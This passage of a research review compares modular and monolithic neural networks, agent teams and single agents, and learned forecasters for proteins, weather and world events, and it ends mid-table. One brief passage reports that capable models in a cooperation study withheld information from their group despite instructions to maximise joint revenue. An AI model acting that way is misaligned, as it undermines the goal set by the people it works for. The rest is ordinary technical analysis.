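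A network can also use all its modules equally and still fail to specialise. Mittal and colleagues included a control that set the weights at random. It did not collapse, but every module contributed to every rule. Developers of mixture-of-experts networks often add a training penalty for uneven use of the experts, and this control suggests that such a penalty could prevent collapse without making the modules specialise. Collapse and poor specialisation both grew worse as the number of rules increased, and both remained, slightly reduced, when the network set its weights from the rule label alone.

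Mittal and colleagues generated new examples at every training step, so lack of data can't explain these failures, and the experiment did not test whether modular networks need fewer examples. The networks could represent the correct division but training did not find it, so the obstacle was search. Mittal and colleagues also used generic training settings for every model, and the choice of settings can matter a great deal. *THEIA* (2026) compares a four-part network for a logic with three truth values against monolithic networks with about 1.8 times as many parameters. One Transformer never did better than guessing, about 43 per cent accuracy, at the networks' shared learning rate. Another Transformer, with a different internal arrangement and its own tuning, could handle chains of reasoning longer than those it had trained on.

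### Whether monolithic networks form modules

The case for modular AI also assumes that a monolithic network can't learn the same structure as easily by itself. Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020), in *Are Neural Nets Modular?*, tested this by looking for modules inside trained monolithic networks. They froze a network's weights, then searched for a small subset that could still do one part of the task with the rest deleted.

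In one experiment, a network learned both to add and to multiply two-digit numbers, keeping only the last two digits of the result. It specialised to some extent, using partly separate weights for the two operations, especially in the middle layers. In another experiment, networks received four numbers and had to add the first pair and the second pair. A programmer would write one addition routine and call it twice. When Csordás and colleagues deleted the weights needed for the first sum, accuracy on the second was still 94 per cent in a simple feedforward network and 100 per cent in a recurrent one. The networks had learned addition twice, in separate weights, and each copy had learned only from its own pair of numbers.

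Csordás and colleagues suggest that routing makes reuse difficult. To reuse one addition routine, a network has to bring both pairs of numbers to it in the same format and send each result to a different place. An ordinary network has to do this with the same weights that transform the data. They found a similar lack of reuse in networks that translate commands such as "jump twice" into sequences of actions. These networks relied on particular weights for particular combinations of words, although the same rules covered all the combinations.

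Some of the structure in monolithic networks may not be visible in single neurons or weights. Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026), in *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, looked for it in combinations of activity across many neurons. They trained recurrent networks on 11 simple cognitive tasks, chose two that have no computation in common, and tried to disable each without harming the other. They scored the separation with an index that rises when a deletion harms only its intended task. In one type of network, deleting individual neurons scored 0.00, but deleting combinations of activity scored up to 0.47. They also separated content from style in vision models and grammar from meaning in language models.

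This shows that networks without specialised neurons can still have modules. It doesn't contradict the finding about reuse, because a network has nothing to reuse between two unrelated tasks. The experimenters also had to know which two functions they wanted before they could find the combinations, so the method doesn't give engineers a ready-made division of the network into parts.

*Modular connectivity in neural networks emerges from Poisson noise-motivated regularisation* (Qian, Liang and Fiete, 2025) presents a way to make ordinary networks separate their own connections. The task has four inputs and four outputs, and each output is an unrelated function of one input. A network trained in the usual way mixes the four inputs in its early layers and unmixes them later. When Qian and colleagues added random noise to each neuron, with more noise for more active neurons, the networks developed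 four separate channels. Unmixing requires exact cancellation, which noise disrupts, so keeping the inputs apart gives smaller errors. A training penalty had the same effect without noise. For each connection, it multiplies the square of the weight by the square of the activity of the neuron that feeds it.

The number of examples the networks needed to do this grew exponentially with the number of inputs. To establish that an output doesn't depend on some input, a learner has to compare examples that lie close together, and these become very rare as inputs are added. Qian and colleagues estimate that D inputs require on the order of D × r^D examples, where r is the number needed to learn a function of one input. If r is 10, that is about 40,000 examples for four inputs and 800 million for eight. A learner that already has the right structure may need only about ten in either case, because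 each example contains a value for every separate function.

Learning theory implies that discovering how inputs group together can be much easier than it was for the networks of Qian and colleagues, but only for a learner that has already excluded all ungrouped functions. Those networks could still represent functions that mix all the inputs, so they had to rule these out from the data. Once a network was modular, it generalised well to inputs outside the range of its training data. Discovering the modules may therefore be worth the effort if many later tasks can use the same ones.

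### Decompositions supplied by people

In *Limits of End-to-End Learning*, Glasmachers (2017) compared training a single module with training a chain of them end to end. Each module had 94 weights and had to reproduce one of ten symbols after passing it through four hidden units. A single module learned this easily, but each module added to the chain made training take roughly ten times as long. With five modules, eight runs out of ten had not succeeded after a billion gradient calculations. An untrained module scrambles the training signal for all the modules before it, so none of them receives useful corrections until the others have partly learned.

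A network for reading handwritten digits, which was about 99.3 per cent accurate when trained by itself, also learned nothing when four untrained modules were attached to its output. Glasmachers also built a planner for a simple board game out of two modules, one to predict the result of each move and one to choose the moves. Training them together succeeded in only 47 runs out of 100. In the other runs, the planner soon settled on turning on the spot, which avoided penalties but never reached the goal. Either module learned easily when the other was already correct, so the solution was to train the predictor first, on random moves, and then the chooser.

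Glasmachers calls these problems somewhat contrived, and they are weak evidence about current systems. Engineers have since trained far deeper networks end to end with the help of shortcut connections, which carry signals past several layers and which his chains lacked. The planner is more instructive because its two modules depend on each other for training data as well as training signal, so the predictor learns only about the moves that the chooser tries.

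Melnik, Schilling and colleagues (2019), in *Modularization of End-to-End Learning*, report a much larger saving on three Atari video games, Breakout, Pong and Pinball. One module predicts the ball's path, another learns the best part of the paddle to hit the ball with, and a third moves the paddle into position. The system reached human-level play in under 25,000 steps, or 10–15 minutes of play. They say end-to-end learning needs about 25 million steps, a thousand times as many.

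The comparison counts work that people did as a benefit of the modules. Melnik and colleagues wrote filters for these games that pick out the ball and paddle by colour, shape and movement, so their system did not have to learn to recognise them. They took the figure of 25 million from earlier research. They did not train a monolithic network on the output of the same filters, a test that would have separated the effect of the modules from that of the filters. They also describe automating the decomposition as an unsolved problem. All three games consist mainly of hitting a moving ball, and a game with other kinds of interaction would need more modules designed by people.

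## Controlled comparisons of single agents and agent teams

The networks in those experiments had to learn their tasks from scratch. A language model is already trained when an engineer puts it to work, so splitting a task among several copies saves no training data. An agent team can still help in other ways, because each copy has less to keep track of, several copies can work at once, and one can check another's results. But the copies have to use tokens on messages, and the receiver doesn't see what the sender leaves out.

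Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, measured this trade-off in 260 configurations, each combining a language model, a way of organising the agents and a *benchmark* (a standard set of test tasks). The nine models came from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Earlier comparisons had often given teams different prompts, tools or amounts of computation from single agents. Kim and colleagues aimed to hold all three equal, so that any difference in success would come from how the agents were organised.

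### Five ways to organise agents

A single agent repeatedly chooses an action, such as a web search, and reads the result, with its whole history available at every step. The four kinds of team differ in which agents can send messages to which.

In an *independent* team, three agents attempt the same task without contact, and a final step joins their outputs without comparing them or taking a vote. A *centralised* team has an orchestrator, an agent that hands out sub-tasks to three workers, checks what they send back and decides what to do next. The workers can't message one another. A *decentralised* team has no leader. Its three agents debate for three rounds and settle on an answer by consensus. A *hybrid* team has an orchestrator but also lets the workers exchange some messages directly.

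The amounts of computation were probably less equal than Kim and colleagues intended. They report giving every system the same budget of reasoning tokens, about 4,800 per trial. Yet their settings allow a single agent ten steps and a centralised team up to 45 (three workers taking three steps in each of five rounds). Centralised teams also had almost the same success rate as single agents but about a third as many successes per thousand tokens, which implies that they used about three times as many tokens. If the comparison did favour the teams in this way, the evidence is stronger where they did worse than single agents and weaker where they did better.

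### Where teams gain and where they lose

The table gives single agents' average success rate on each benchmark, and the relative change for the best and worst kinds of team. For example, a rise from 34.9 to 63.1 per cent is listed as +80.8%.

| Benchmark | Single agent | Best team | Worst team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finance Agent (questions for a junior financial analyst) | 34.9% | +80.8%, centralised | +57%, independent |
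| BrowseComp-Plus (finding information across websites) | 31.8% | +9.2%, decentralised | −35%, independent |
| Workbench (office tasks such as email and calendars) | 62.9% | +5.6%, decentralised | −11%, independent |
| Terminal-Bench (computer administration by typed commands) | 34.4% | +1.7%, independent | −19.2%, centralised |
| SWE-bench Verified (repairing real software) | 52.2% | −2.1%, hybrid | −14.9%, independent |
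| PlanCraft (making items in the video game Minecraft) | 56.8% | −39.1%, hybrid | −70.0%, independent |

Across all benchmarks and kinds of team, the average change was −0.3 per cent. The financial questions account for nearly all the gains, and without them the average would be a loss of about 15 per cent.

Kim and colleagues explain the two extremes by what the agents did. When a team answers a question about a company, one worker can read news about regulation, another the company's official filings, and a third the effects on its operations. None of them needs the others' results until the orchestrator combines them. A single agent makes these searches one after another and covers less material. In Minecraft, by contrast, each step depends on the last. To make a stone wall, a single agent looks up the recipe, moves six blocks into the crafting grid and crafts the wall. A centralised team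 assigned one worker to look up the recipe and another to check the inventory, so only the third worker did anything necessary. The recipe took one instant search, and every agent could already see the inventory.

This fits Simon's account, in which a system divides well when its parts interact weakly. However, Kim and colleagues did not measure in advance how well each task divides. They gave each benchmark a complexity score, but the score partly reflects how much teams lost, and it is nearly the same for finance (0.41) and Minecraft (0.42). Their explanation therefore relies on agents' records that they read after the results were known.

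### Split budgets and compressed messages

With a fixed token budget, adding agents leaves fewer tokens for each. If three workers share 4,800 tokens equally and send no messages, each has 1,600. On PlanCraft, an agent uses most of its share to track the inventory and the rules before it can tell the others anything, and writing messages then leaves fewer tokens for reasoning.

The messages also have to compress what each agent has found. A single agent can consult its full history, whereas a member of a team has only its own history and what the others pass on. This is interface loss, and here no designer has specified what the interface must carry. *Single-agent or Multi-agent Systems?* (Gao, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes a team of three solvers working on a mathematics problem. One solver found the right answer, 55. A summariser then told the next round only that the three results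 were inconsistent, and the same solver changed its answer to 28.

Sending more information does not always help. In a programming team that Gao and colleagues studied, the analyst and the tester raised so many unlikely cases, such as a file name made only of spaces, that the agent writing the code failed at the basic task. A single agent has no teammates to distract it, though it can still overthink a problem.

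Kim and colleagues counted each time an agent reasoned and responded as one *turn*. A single agent took 7.2 turns on average, an independent team 11.4, a decentralised team 26.1, a centralised team 27.7 and a hybrid team 44.3. From these averages they estimate that the number of turns grows roughly as the 1.7th power of the number of agents, and they conclude that under a fixed budget each agent has too little capacity to reason once a team has more than three or four members. That limit can't be universal, because Gemini 2.0 Flash, one of the weaker models, did best with seven agents when they varied the number from one to nine.

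They also argue that teams suffer most on tasks with many tools, because agents with small budgets can't manage complicated tool use. Their statistics barely support this. In the equation they fitted, the effect of a system's efficiency becomes more negative as the number of tools rises. The single agent is the most efficient system, so taken at face value, this means it does worse relative to teams when there are more tools. Workbench has the most tools, 16, and decentralised teams did slightly better than single agents there.

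### The cost of a larger team

A team of n agents that can all message one another has n(n − 1)/2 possible pairs, which is six for four agents and 496 for 32. If all messages go through a coordinator, 32 agents have only 31 links. Wu, Liang and Hu (2026), in *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems*, take this argument from Fred Brooks, who used it in *The Mythical Man-Month* to explain why adding people to a software project can slow it down. They gave agents fixed roles, such as product manager and engineer, and had teams of one to 32 write eight web applications.

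Total token use rose with every increase in team size. Tokens per agent fell at first, were lowest at about eight agents for most of the applications, and then rose. Wu and colleagues call this size the empirical optimum, but tokens per agent is a poor guide to the best team size, because it falls whenever a new agent uses fewer tokens than the average, even if that agent contributes nothing. Whoever runs the team also pays for the total. Wu and colleagues did not compare the quality of the applications across team sizes.

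In a test on five applications, a team of specialists under a coordinator completed 85.7 per cent of the required functions, while Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, completed 82.0 per cent. The two used about the same number of tokens, but the team took 214 seconds on average, compared with 160 for Claude Code. Almost all of the team's lead came from two of the five applications, so the result is better evidence that a well-organised team can match a single agent than that it can beat one.

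The increase in token use is much larger in other comparisons. On short programming problems, Gao and colleagues' teams read about five times as many tokens as a single agent. On AIME, a difficult mathematics competition, they read 220 times as many and wrote 11 times as many. Kim and colleagues give a figure of 15 times as many tokens, citing Anthropic's 2025 account of its multi-agent research system, in which a team of agents searches for information. When the differences are this large, a team's higher score does not by itself show that dividing the work helped, because a single agent given the same number of tokens might have used them to check its answer or try again.

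### How errors spread through a team

Kim and colleagues report that independent teams amplified errors 17.2 times, decentralised teams 7.8 times, hybrid teams 5.1 times and centralised teams 4.4 times. These figures are estimates, based on the tokens in the agents' records, of how much extra work coordination failures cause. They can't be ratios of task failure rates, because single agents already failed 53 per cent of the time, and a team that failed every task would fail less than twice as often. It is unclear how to apply the paper's definition to independent teams, whose agents do not coordinate.

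Kim and colleagues put the increase in failed tasks at only about 1.1 to 1.3 times. On average, independent teams failed 63.0 per cent of tasks, 1.18 times as many as single agents, while centralised teams failed 53.7 per cent, about the same as single agents. Central checking seems to catch some kinds of mistake. Agents overlooked something already established in 24.1 per cent of cases in independent teams and 8.3 per cent in centralised ones, and contradictions fell from 16.8 to 9.1 per cent. But the orchestrator's checks only roughly offset the drawbacks of teamwork, so overall success was almost unchanged. Hybrid teams, which have the most complicated rules for messages, had coordination failures in 12.4 per cent of cases, compared with 1.8 per cent for centralised teams.

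In *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) catalogue failures in more detail. They analysed 1,642 records from seven widely used systems for building agent teams, which failed on between 41 and 86.7 per cent of tasks, and identified 14 kinds of failure in three groups. The first group comes from the design of the system, as when agents repeat steps they have already finished. The second arises between agents, as when one ignores information from another. The third consists of missing or faulty checks on the result. Cemri and colleagues also found that changing one team's workflow raised its success by 9.4 per cent, so a designer can correct some of these failures by reorganising the team, without a better model.

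All of their records come from teams, so they can't show how many of the failures are due to teamwork, since a single agent can also repeat a step or stop without checking its answer. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) gives evidence that the way a team is organised affects how it fails. It describes three teams making forecasts. In a team whose members criticised one another, the majority talked a correct minority out of its view. In a pipeline, later agents gave a confident probability without checking whether earlier ones had found any real evidence. A team told to reach consensus settled near the midpoint. These single cases illustrate the pattern but don't show how common it is.

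### Whether teams still help as models improve

Many early reports of large gains from agent teams involved weaker models. Gao and colleagues repeated three of these experiments, all originally run with early versions of ChatGPT, using Gemini 2.0 Flash. HumanEval and MBPP consist of short programming problems, and GSM8K consists of school mathematics problems. The last column gives the share of the single agent's failures that the team eliminated, calculated from the success rates.

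| Benchmark | ChatGPT, alone and in a team | Gemini 2.0 Flash, alone and in a team | Failures eliminated, ChatGPT and Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 67.0%, 87.7% | 90.2%, 93.2% | 63%, 31% |
| MBPP | 52.2%, 68.2% | 79.6%, 80.8% | 33%, 6% |
| GSM8K | 77%, 85% | 93.8%, 94.6% | 35%, 13% |

A team can't gain 20 points when a single agent already scores 90 per cent, so the teams' advantage was bound to shrink somewhat. But the teams also eliminated a smaller share of the remaining failures, which the limited room for improvement does not explain. Gao and colleagues also compared Gemini 1.5 Flash with Gemini 2.0 Flash. The newer model solved more tasks both alone and in a team, but the numbers solved only by the team and only by the single agent hardly changed, so the team's net advantage stayed about the same. On AIME, the hardest of their mathematics benchmarks, teams still did consistently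 better than single agents.

Kim and colleagues propose that adding agents makes performance worse once a single agent succeeds on more than about 45 per cent of tasks. In their fitted equation, with the other measures held fixed, the effect of adding agents is proportional to 0.040 − 0.236P, where P is the single agent's success rate in standard deviations above or below its average. The effect becomes negative when P exceeds 0.040/0.236, or about 0.17, which corresponds to a success rate of about 45 per cent.

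The estimate of 0.040 is very uncertain, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from −0.074 to 0.155. Even if 0.236 is exactly right, that interval means the threshold could be anywhere from 0.31 standard deviations below the average to 0.66 above it. The estimate of 0.236 is also uncertain. Its p-value, the probability of an estimate at least this far from zero if there were no real effect, is 0.004 on the simplest calculation. It rises to 0.105 after accounting for similarities between configurations from the same benchmark, since all 260 come from only six benchmarks.

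Kim and colleagues nevertheless call this their most robust finding, because the equation's separate term for the single agent's success remains significant after that correction. But that term is positive, which means only that teams tend to do well where single agents do. Another term that remains significant suggests that error amplification does more harm when single agents are already successful, which lends some indirect support to the idea of a threshold.

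Direct comparisons are more favourable to the threshold. On SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench, it correctly predicts whether any kind of team will beat the single agent for 15 of 16 combinations of model and benchmark. Below the threshold this is a weak test, because the best of four teams may win by luck, especially with only 20 tasks per comparison. At or above it, even the best team failed to beat the single agent in six of seven cases. This could also be partly luck, since a single agent that happens to score well on 20 tasks is hard to beat. The averages in the first table fit the threshold less well. Decentralised teams gained on Workbench, where single agents succeed 62.9 per cent of the time, and three of the four kinds of team lost on Terminal-Bench, where single agents succeed only 34.4 per cent of the time.

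### How well the equation predicts

Kim and colleagues tested the full equation on configurations they had left out when fitting it. It accounted for 37.3 per cent of the variation in success rates (a cross-validated R² of 0.373). A simpler equation, using only the model's general ability, the number of tools and the number of agents, accounted for 36.0 per cent, so the detailed measures of coordination added only 1.3 percentage points. One reason may be that Kim and colleagues gave each kind of team one set of coordination values and used it for every benchmark, which left only five sets from which to separate the effects of messages, overlap and errors.

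The equation did much better at choosing between kinds of organisation. It correctly predicted the best one for 87 per cent of the configurations left out, compared with 54 per cent for a rule based only on the model's ability and 20 per cent for random choice. The two results are compatible, because predicted scores can all be wrong and still rank the systems correctly. But the configurations left out came from the same six benchmarks, and each benchmark has a different number of tools, so the number of tools can partly act as a proxy for the benchmark itself.

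When Kim and colleagues applied the equation to three newer models on BrowseComp-Plus, it predicted that hybrid teams would do best with all three, at 56 per cent success. Hybrid teams achieved between 39 and 44 per cent, and the best team for each model was centralised or decentralised. The results do fit the general idea that teams help less when a single agent already does well. GPT-5.2 rose from 45 per cent alone to 48 per cent in its best team, while Gemini 3 Pro rose from 36 to 50 per cent and Gemini 3 Flash from 34 to 48 per cent.

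The study included no models from 2026, so it is not yet known whether the 45 per cent threshold holds for this year's models. If it does, better models will pass it on more of the existing benchmarks, and teams will stop being useful there, but teams could remain useful on harder tasks that divide well.

Other recent work suggests that more capable models do not necessarily make better teams. Stanford HAI's *AI Coding Agents Fail at Teamwork* (2026) reports that two models programming together did worse than one alone. *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* tested groups of agents that were told to maximise their joint revenue and could help one another at no loss to themselves. OpenAI's o3 achieved only 17 per cent of the best possible group result, while the weaker o3-mini achieved 50 per cent. Several capable models withheld information although they gained nothing by it. Small incentives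 to share improved those models' results, and explicit communication rules roughly doubled the performance of models that had lacked competence.

### Roles without specialised training

These experiments mostly test the division of labour and provide little evidence about specialised training. Kim and colleagues did not retrain any model, and their agents differ only in their instructions and, in some tests, in size. A copy of GPT-5 instructed to study company filings knows no more about filings than the copy instructed to study the news. Such a comparison can't show the savings in data and search that learning theory predicts for separately trained modules, or the advantage of a module that does its own part better than any general model.

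*OpenAI single-agent LLM architecture reduces computational overhead relative to multi-agent orchestration* shows that giving agents separate roles may add little by itself. The study simulates decisions for a Mars rover. One system divides them among agents for telemetry, terrain, risk and mission planning, and the other gives a single model all the information. The single model's decisions were slightly more accurate, though the difference was not statistically significant. It also used far fewer tokens and much less time.

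Kim and colleagues tested 13 mixed-model teams on BrowseComp-Plus. Centralised mixed teams scored 12.6 percentage points lower on average than teams using only the stronger model, while decentralised ones scored 2.0 points higher. Most of the mixed teams combined a strong model with a weaker one from the same company, so the experiment tested differences in general ability more than in expertise.

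A full test would train a specialist for each part of a task and a general model on the same data, then give both systems equal computation. Kim and colleagues leave teams of models with specialised training to future work, and published comparisons of this kind from 2025 and 2026 are hard to find. The closest is *MoCo* (2026), which tests many ways of combining language models on 25 sets of tasks. On average, combinations did better than models working alone in 61.0 per cent of settings, and the most effective methods improved results by up to 25.8 per cent. These results are better than those of Kim and colleagues' teams, but the averages do not separate the effect of specialised training from the benefit of using several models.

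## Prediction with scarce data: proteins, weather and world events

The LessWrong commenter expected modules to have their greatest advantage in predicting complex systems over long periods, because data for such predictions are always scarce. Researchers have since built many systems to predict protein shapes, the weather and world events, some with separately trained parts and others with parts trained together. In each field, the amount of data and prior knowledge the builders had matters.

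### Protein structure

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape. Finding that shape in a laboratory can take months or years. CASP, a contest held every two years, tests prediction methods on proteins whose shapes laboratories have found but not yet published. Its main score, GDT, runs from 0 to 100 and is roughly the percentage of amino acids that a method places close to their true positions.

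The first AlphaFold, which the AI company DeepMind entered in a 2018 structure-prediction contest, was a pipeline. *Improved protein structure prediction using potentials from deep learning* (Senior, Evans and colleagues, 2020) describes it. A neural network took in the protein's sequence and related sequences from other organisms. Amino acids that touch each other tend to mutate together, so the related sequences contain clues about which parts of the chain are close. The network predicted the angles along the chain and, for every pair of amino acids, a probability for each possible distance between them. An optimisation procedure that involved no training then bent a model of the chain until it fitted these predictions.

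The table of distances is an interface, and its labels require no extra data collection because a computer can calculate the distances from any known structure. The network trained on about 29,000 domains, which are compact sections of proteins. AlphaFold produced accurate shapes for 24 of the 43 domains at CASP for which no similar structure was available as a guide, while the next best method did so for 14. A shape and its mirror image have exactly the same distances, so the fitting procedure also needed the angles to tell them apart.

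DeepMind trained AlphaFold 2, its 2020 entry, end to end. Its median GDT was 92.4 across all targets and 87 on the hardest ones, where the first AlphaFold had scored a little under 60 two years earlier. Known structures were scarce, and DeepMind put the training data at about 170,000 of them. Jumper, Evans and colleagues (2021) explain in *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* that they also had an early version predict structures for about 350,000 of the many sequences without known structures, and used its most confident predictions as further training data.

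Jumper and colleagues dropped the separate fitting step but built a great deal of knowledge into the network. The three distances between any three points have to be consistent, so the network revises its estimate for each pair of amino acids using the pairs that either of them forms with a third. It treats each amino acid as a rigid body with a position and an orientation, and its calculations come out the same however the protein is turned in space. The network was still trained to predict the distances that the fitting step had used, as an extra target alongside the main one of putting the atoms in the right places.

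The two AlphaFolds differ in too many ways for their scores to show what joint training contributed. Jumper and colleagues tested this more directly within AlphaFold 2. When they trained the earlier layers only on the extra targets, without using errors in the final structure to adjust them, accuracy fell. The distance labels were useful, but they could not replace training on the final structure.

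The built-in knowledge appears to greatly reduce the data needed. *OpenFold* (Ahdritz, Bouatta and colleagues, 2024) retrained a copy of AlphaFold 2 on smaller sets of proteins. With 10,000 chains, under 8 per cent of the full set, the copy was nearly as accurate early in training as one trained on all the data. This fits the finding from learning theory that ruling out candidates in advance reduces the data needed, even with end-to-end training.

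AlphaFold 3 removed some of this structure. Abramson, Adler and colleagues (2024), in *Accurate structure prediction of biomolecular interactions with AlphaFold 3*, replaced the rigid bodies with a diffusion model, which starts from randomly scattered atoms and moves them step by step into place. It has no built-in rule about rotation and learns to handle it from randomly rotated examples. The change made it much easier to model DNA, RNA and drug molecules as well as proteins, since one scheme now covers every kind of atom. It also brought back some errors. On one benchmark of drug-like molecules, 4.4 per cent of predictions had the wrong handedness somewhere. The model also tended to predict orderly structure in parts of proteins that have no fixed shape, until the developers added AlphaFold 2's predictions for such regions to its training data.

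### Weather

A conventional weather forecast has two main stages. *Data assimilation* combines millions of observations with an earlier forecast to produce an estimate of the atmosphere's current state, called the analysis. A physics simulation then predicts how that state will change. The European forecasting centre ECMWF applied one assimilation system to decades of old observations to create ERA5, the main training set for AI weather models.

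GraphCast, from Google DeepMind, replaces the simulation with a single neural network. It reads the two most recent states of the atmosphere, predicts the state six hours later, and repeats this 40 times for a ten-day forecast. Lam, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues (2023), in *Learning skillful medium-range global weather forecasting*, trained it on 39 years of ERA5, or about 57,000 states. Each state provides a lot of training data, because it has 227 values at each of about a million points on the globe and the same physics applies at all of them. ERA5 also supplies the correct state at every six-hour step. GraphCast is therefore close to the case where one rule is applied many times, in which Joshi and colleagues found that visible steps save data. It did better than ECMWF's main physical forecast on about 90 per cent of 1,380 measures.

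Google's NeuralGCM uses physical equations to calculate the large movements of air and a neural network to supply the effects of processes too small for the model's grid, such as cloud formation. Researchers building earlier hybrids usually trained the network separately, on examples of what the small processes should do. Kochkov, Yuval and colleagues (2024), in *Neural general circulation models for weather and climate*, write that such hybrids often became unstable or drifted once the parts ran together, because the network had never trained on the states that its own errors produced. They wrote the physics code so that training corrections could pass through it, then trained the network on the whole model's forecasts, starting with six-hour forecasts and eventually reaching five days.

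*WeatherBench 2* (Rasp, Hoyer and colleagues, 2024) scores different systems on the same grid and the same year. The table gives approximate errors for 2020, in m²/s², for a standard measure of the large-scale pressure pattern about five kilometres up. Climatology is the average for the time of year.

| System | 3 days ahead | 5 days ahead | 10 days ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECMWF physical forecast | 135 | 305 | 800 |
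| GraphCast | 125 | 275 | 730 |
| NeuralGCM, finest version | 115 | 265 | 750 |
| Climatology | 820 | 820 | 820 |

The hybrid has a small lead at three days, and GraphCast is slightly ahead by ten. The reversal is weak evidence of which design models the atmosphere better, because this score favours blurred forecasts at long range. When a storm could be in either of two places, an average of the two has a smaller expected squared error than a sharp forecast of one of them, and GraphCast's training rewards such blurring. Forecasters can avoid the problem by running an *ensemble* of many slightly different forecasts and scoring the spread of results. NeuralGCM's ensemble did better than ECMWF's physical ensemble on most measures up to 15 days ahead.

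ECMWF put its learned forecaster, AIFS, into operation in February 2025 and an ensemble version that July, reporting gains of up to 20 per cent over its physical models on some measures. It still runs the physical models. In December 2025 the United States weather agency NOAA introduced a forecaster based on GraphCast and an ensemble that pools learned and physical forecasts. NOAA reported that the pooled ensemble generally did better than either kind alone, and that the learned model was worse at predicting the strength of tropical storms.

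GraphCast and AIFS are monolithic forecasters, but each is one module in a larger system that relies on older assimilation software to produce its starting analysis. *End-to-end data-driven weather prediction* (Allen, Markou and colleagues, 2025) describes Aardvark Weather, which replaces that software too. It has three networks. The first estimates the state of the atmosphere from raw observations, the second moves that estimate forward in time, and the third turns the result into local forecasts. The team first trained the networks separately, using ERA5 as interface labels, and then trained all three together on the local forecasts, which reduced temperature errors by a few per cent. Aardvark used about a tenth of the observations that conventional systems use, yet it beat NOAA's physical model on many measures. It works on a much coarser grid than GraphCast and did not generally match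 ECMWF's best forecasts.

Learned forecasting models do worst on the kinds of events that are rarest in their training data. *Numerical models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes* (Zhang, Fischer and colleagues, 2025) found that ECMWF's physical model predicted record heat, cold and wind more accurately than GraphCast and two other learned models. The learned models tended to predict values too close to the old record, and their errors grew the further an event exceeded it. *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?* (Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues, 2025) tested this more directly by removing all strong tropical cyclones from a model's training data. The retrained model could not predict the strongest storms, but a version trained with one ocean's strong storms left in could predict strong storms in another ocean.

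Built-in physics should help in such cases, because the equations hold for storms that nobody has recorded. NeuralGCM has this advantage only for the part of the atmosphere that its equations cover. It can simulate decades of realistic present-day climate, but when Kochkov and colleagues made the sea surface four degrees warmer, its response differed from what scientists expect based on physical models. The network that handles clouds had not been trained on such conditions.

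### World events

Systems that forecast elections, prices and wars have far fewer examples of their own task. In *Approaching Human-Level Forecasting with Language Models*, Halawi, Zhang and colleagues (2024) collected 5,516 suitable yes-or-no questions from five forecasting platforms. Their system was an early version of a pipeline that many later systems adapted. A language model broke each question into sub-questions and wrote search queries. Other steps fetched news articles, discarded irrelevant ones and summarised the rest. Several copies of GPT-4, some with extra training on good examples of forecasting, then reasoned about the summaries and each gave a probability. The system averaged these probabilities, giving less weight to outliers.

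The *Brier score* is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower is better, and always answering 50 per cent scores 0.25. Halawi and colleagues' system scored 0.179 on 914 test questions, while the crowd on the platforms scored 0.149.

Later systems include both simple and elaborate designs. *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters*, by Bastani, Kučinskas and Reynolds, reports on ForecastBench, a test that asks AI systems about events that have not yet happened. Early in 2026, two outside entries shared second place behind superforecasters, people with exceptional records in forecasting contests. The company Cassi built a pipeline that writes sub-questions, searches, filters the results and gathers forecasts from two models. Another model then reads their reasoning and gives a final answer.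 The company xAI gave one model the question and some tools, ran it eight times and averaged the forecasts. Because the two teams used different models, the tie can't show how much Cassi's extra stages helped, but it shows that a very simple design could match a more elaborate one.

By July, Cassi was ahead of xAI. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, entries from Cassi, xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The institute, which runs the test, acknowledges that its human forecasts date from 2024, so it has to extrapolate to compare them with current systems. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the AI systems keep improving while the human baseline stays the same. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' services and so has an interest in the answer,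 but the institute makes much the same point about its own comparison.

About half the questions come from prediction markets and similar platforms, and entrants can see the current market price. Dominus (2026), in *The copier line*, calculated that none of the 527 forecasters tested by August had clearly beaten the price they were given, after correcting for the number of tests. Scores on these questions therefore partly measure how well a system uses other people's forecasts.

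In tournaments run by the forecasting platform Metaculus, elaborate systems have gradually gained an advantage over simple ones. After a tournament in early 2025, Wilson and Bash of Metaculus concluded that the choice of language model mattered most and that additional prompts and software made only a marginal difference. Metaculus enters its own simple bots, which run a search, put the results into one prompt and pool five answers. The best Metaculus bot came second out of 96 bots in the second quarter of 2025. In spring 2026 the best came 18th out of 173, according to Metaculus' *FutureEval Spring Results*. The winner, GreeneiBot2, ran several kinds of research at the same time, including one that took screenshots of the web pages that would settle each question.

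Metaculus' *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026) reports that in autumn 2025, the five best bots with added software scored between 5 and 11 points more per question than a plain version. Since new models were improving scores by about 0.9 points a month, Metaculus estimates that good software improves scores as much as about nine months of progress in models. However, the bots' developers may have added better data, more attempts, corrections for overconfidence and a division into sub-questions all at once, so the gain may not come from the division alone.

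### What the ablations isolate

An ablation removes one component of a system and measures how much worse the rest performs. *Agentic Forecasting using Sequential Bayesian Updating of Linguistic Beliefs* (Murphy, 2026) reports ablations of a forecaster in which one model searches, reads the results and decides what to look up next. After each step, the model writes down its current probability, the evidence for and against, and the questions still open. Murphy tested the forecaster on 400 ForecastBench questions whose answers were already known, with filters to keep those answers out of its searches.

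The scores below use the Brier Index, which is 100 × (1 − √B), where B is the average Brier score. Higher is better, and a forecaster who always answers 50 per cent scores 50. Dataset questions ask about series of numbers, such as whether a share price will rise. The model saw no market prices in these runs.

| Version | Market questions | Dataset questions | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 77.1 | 61.8 | 69.4 |
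| No written summary of beliefs | −2.5 | −3.6 | −3.0 |
| Weaker language model (Kimi) | −2.9 | −3.0 | −3.0 |
| Five searches at once, then reasoning | +1.7 | −9.2 | −3.8 |
| No web search | −8.4 | −0.7 | −4.6 |

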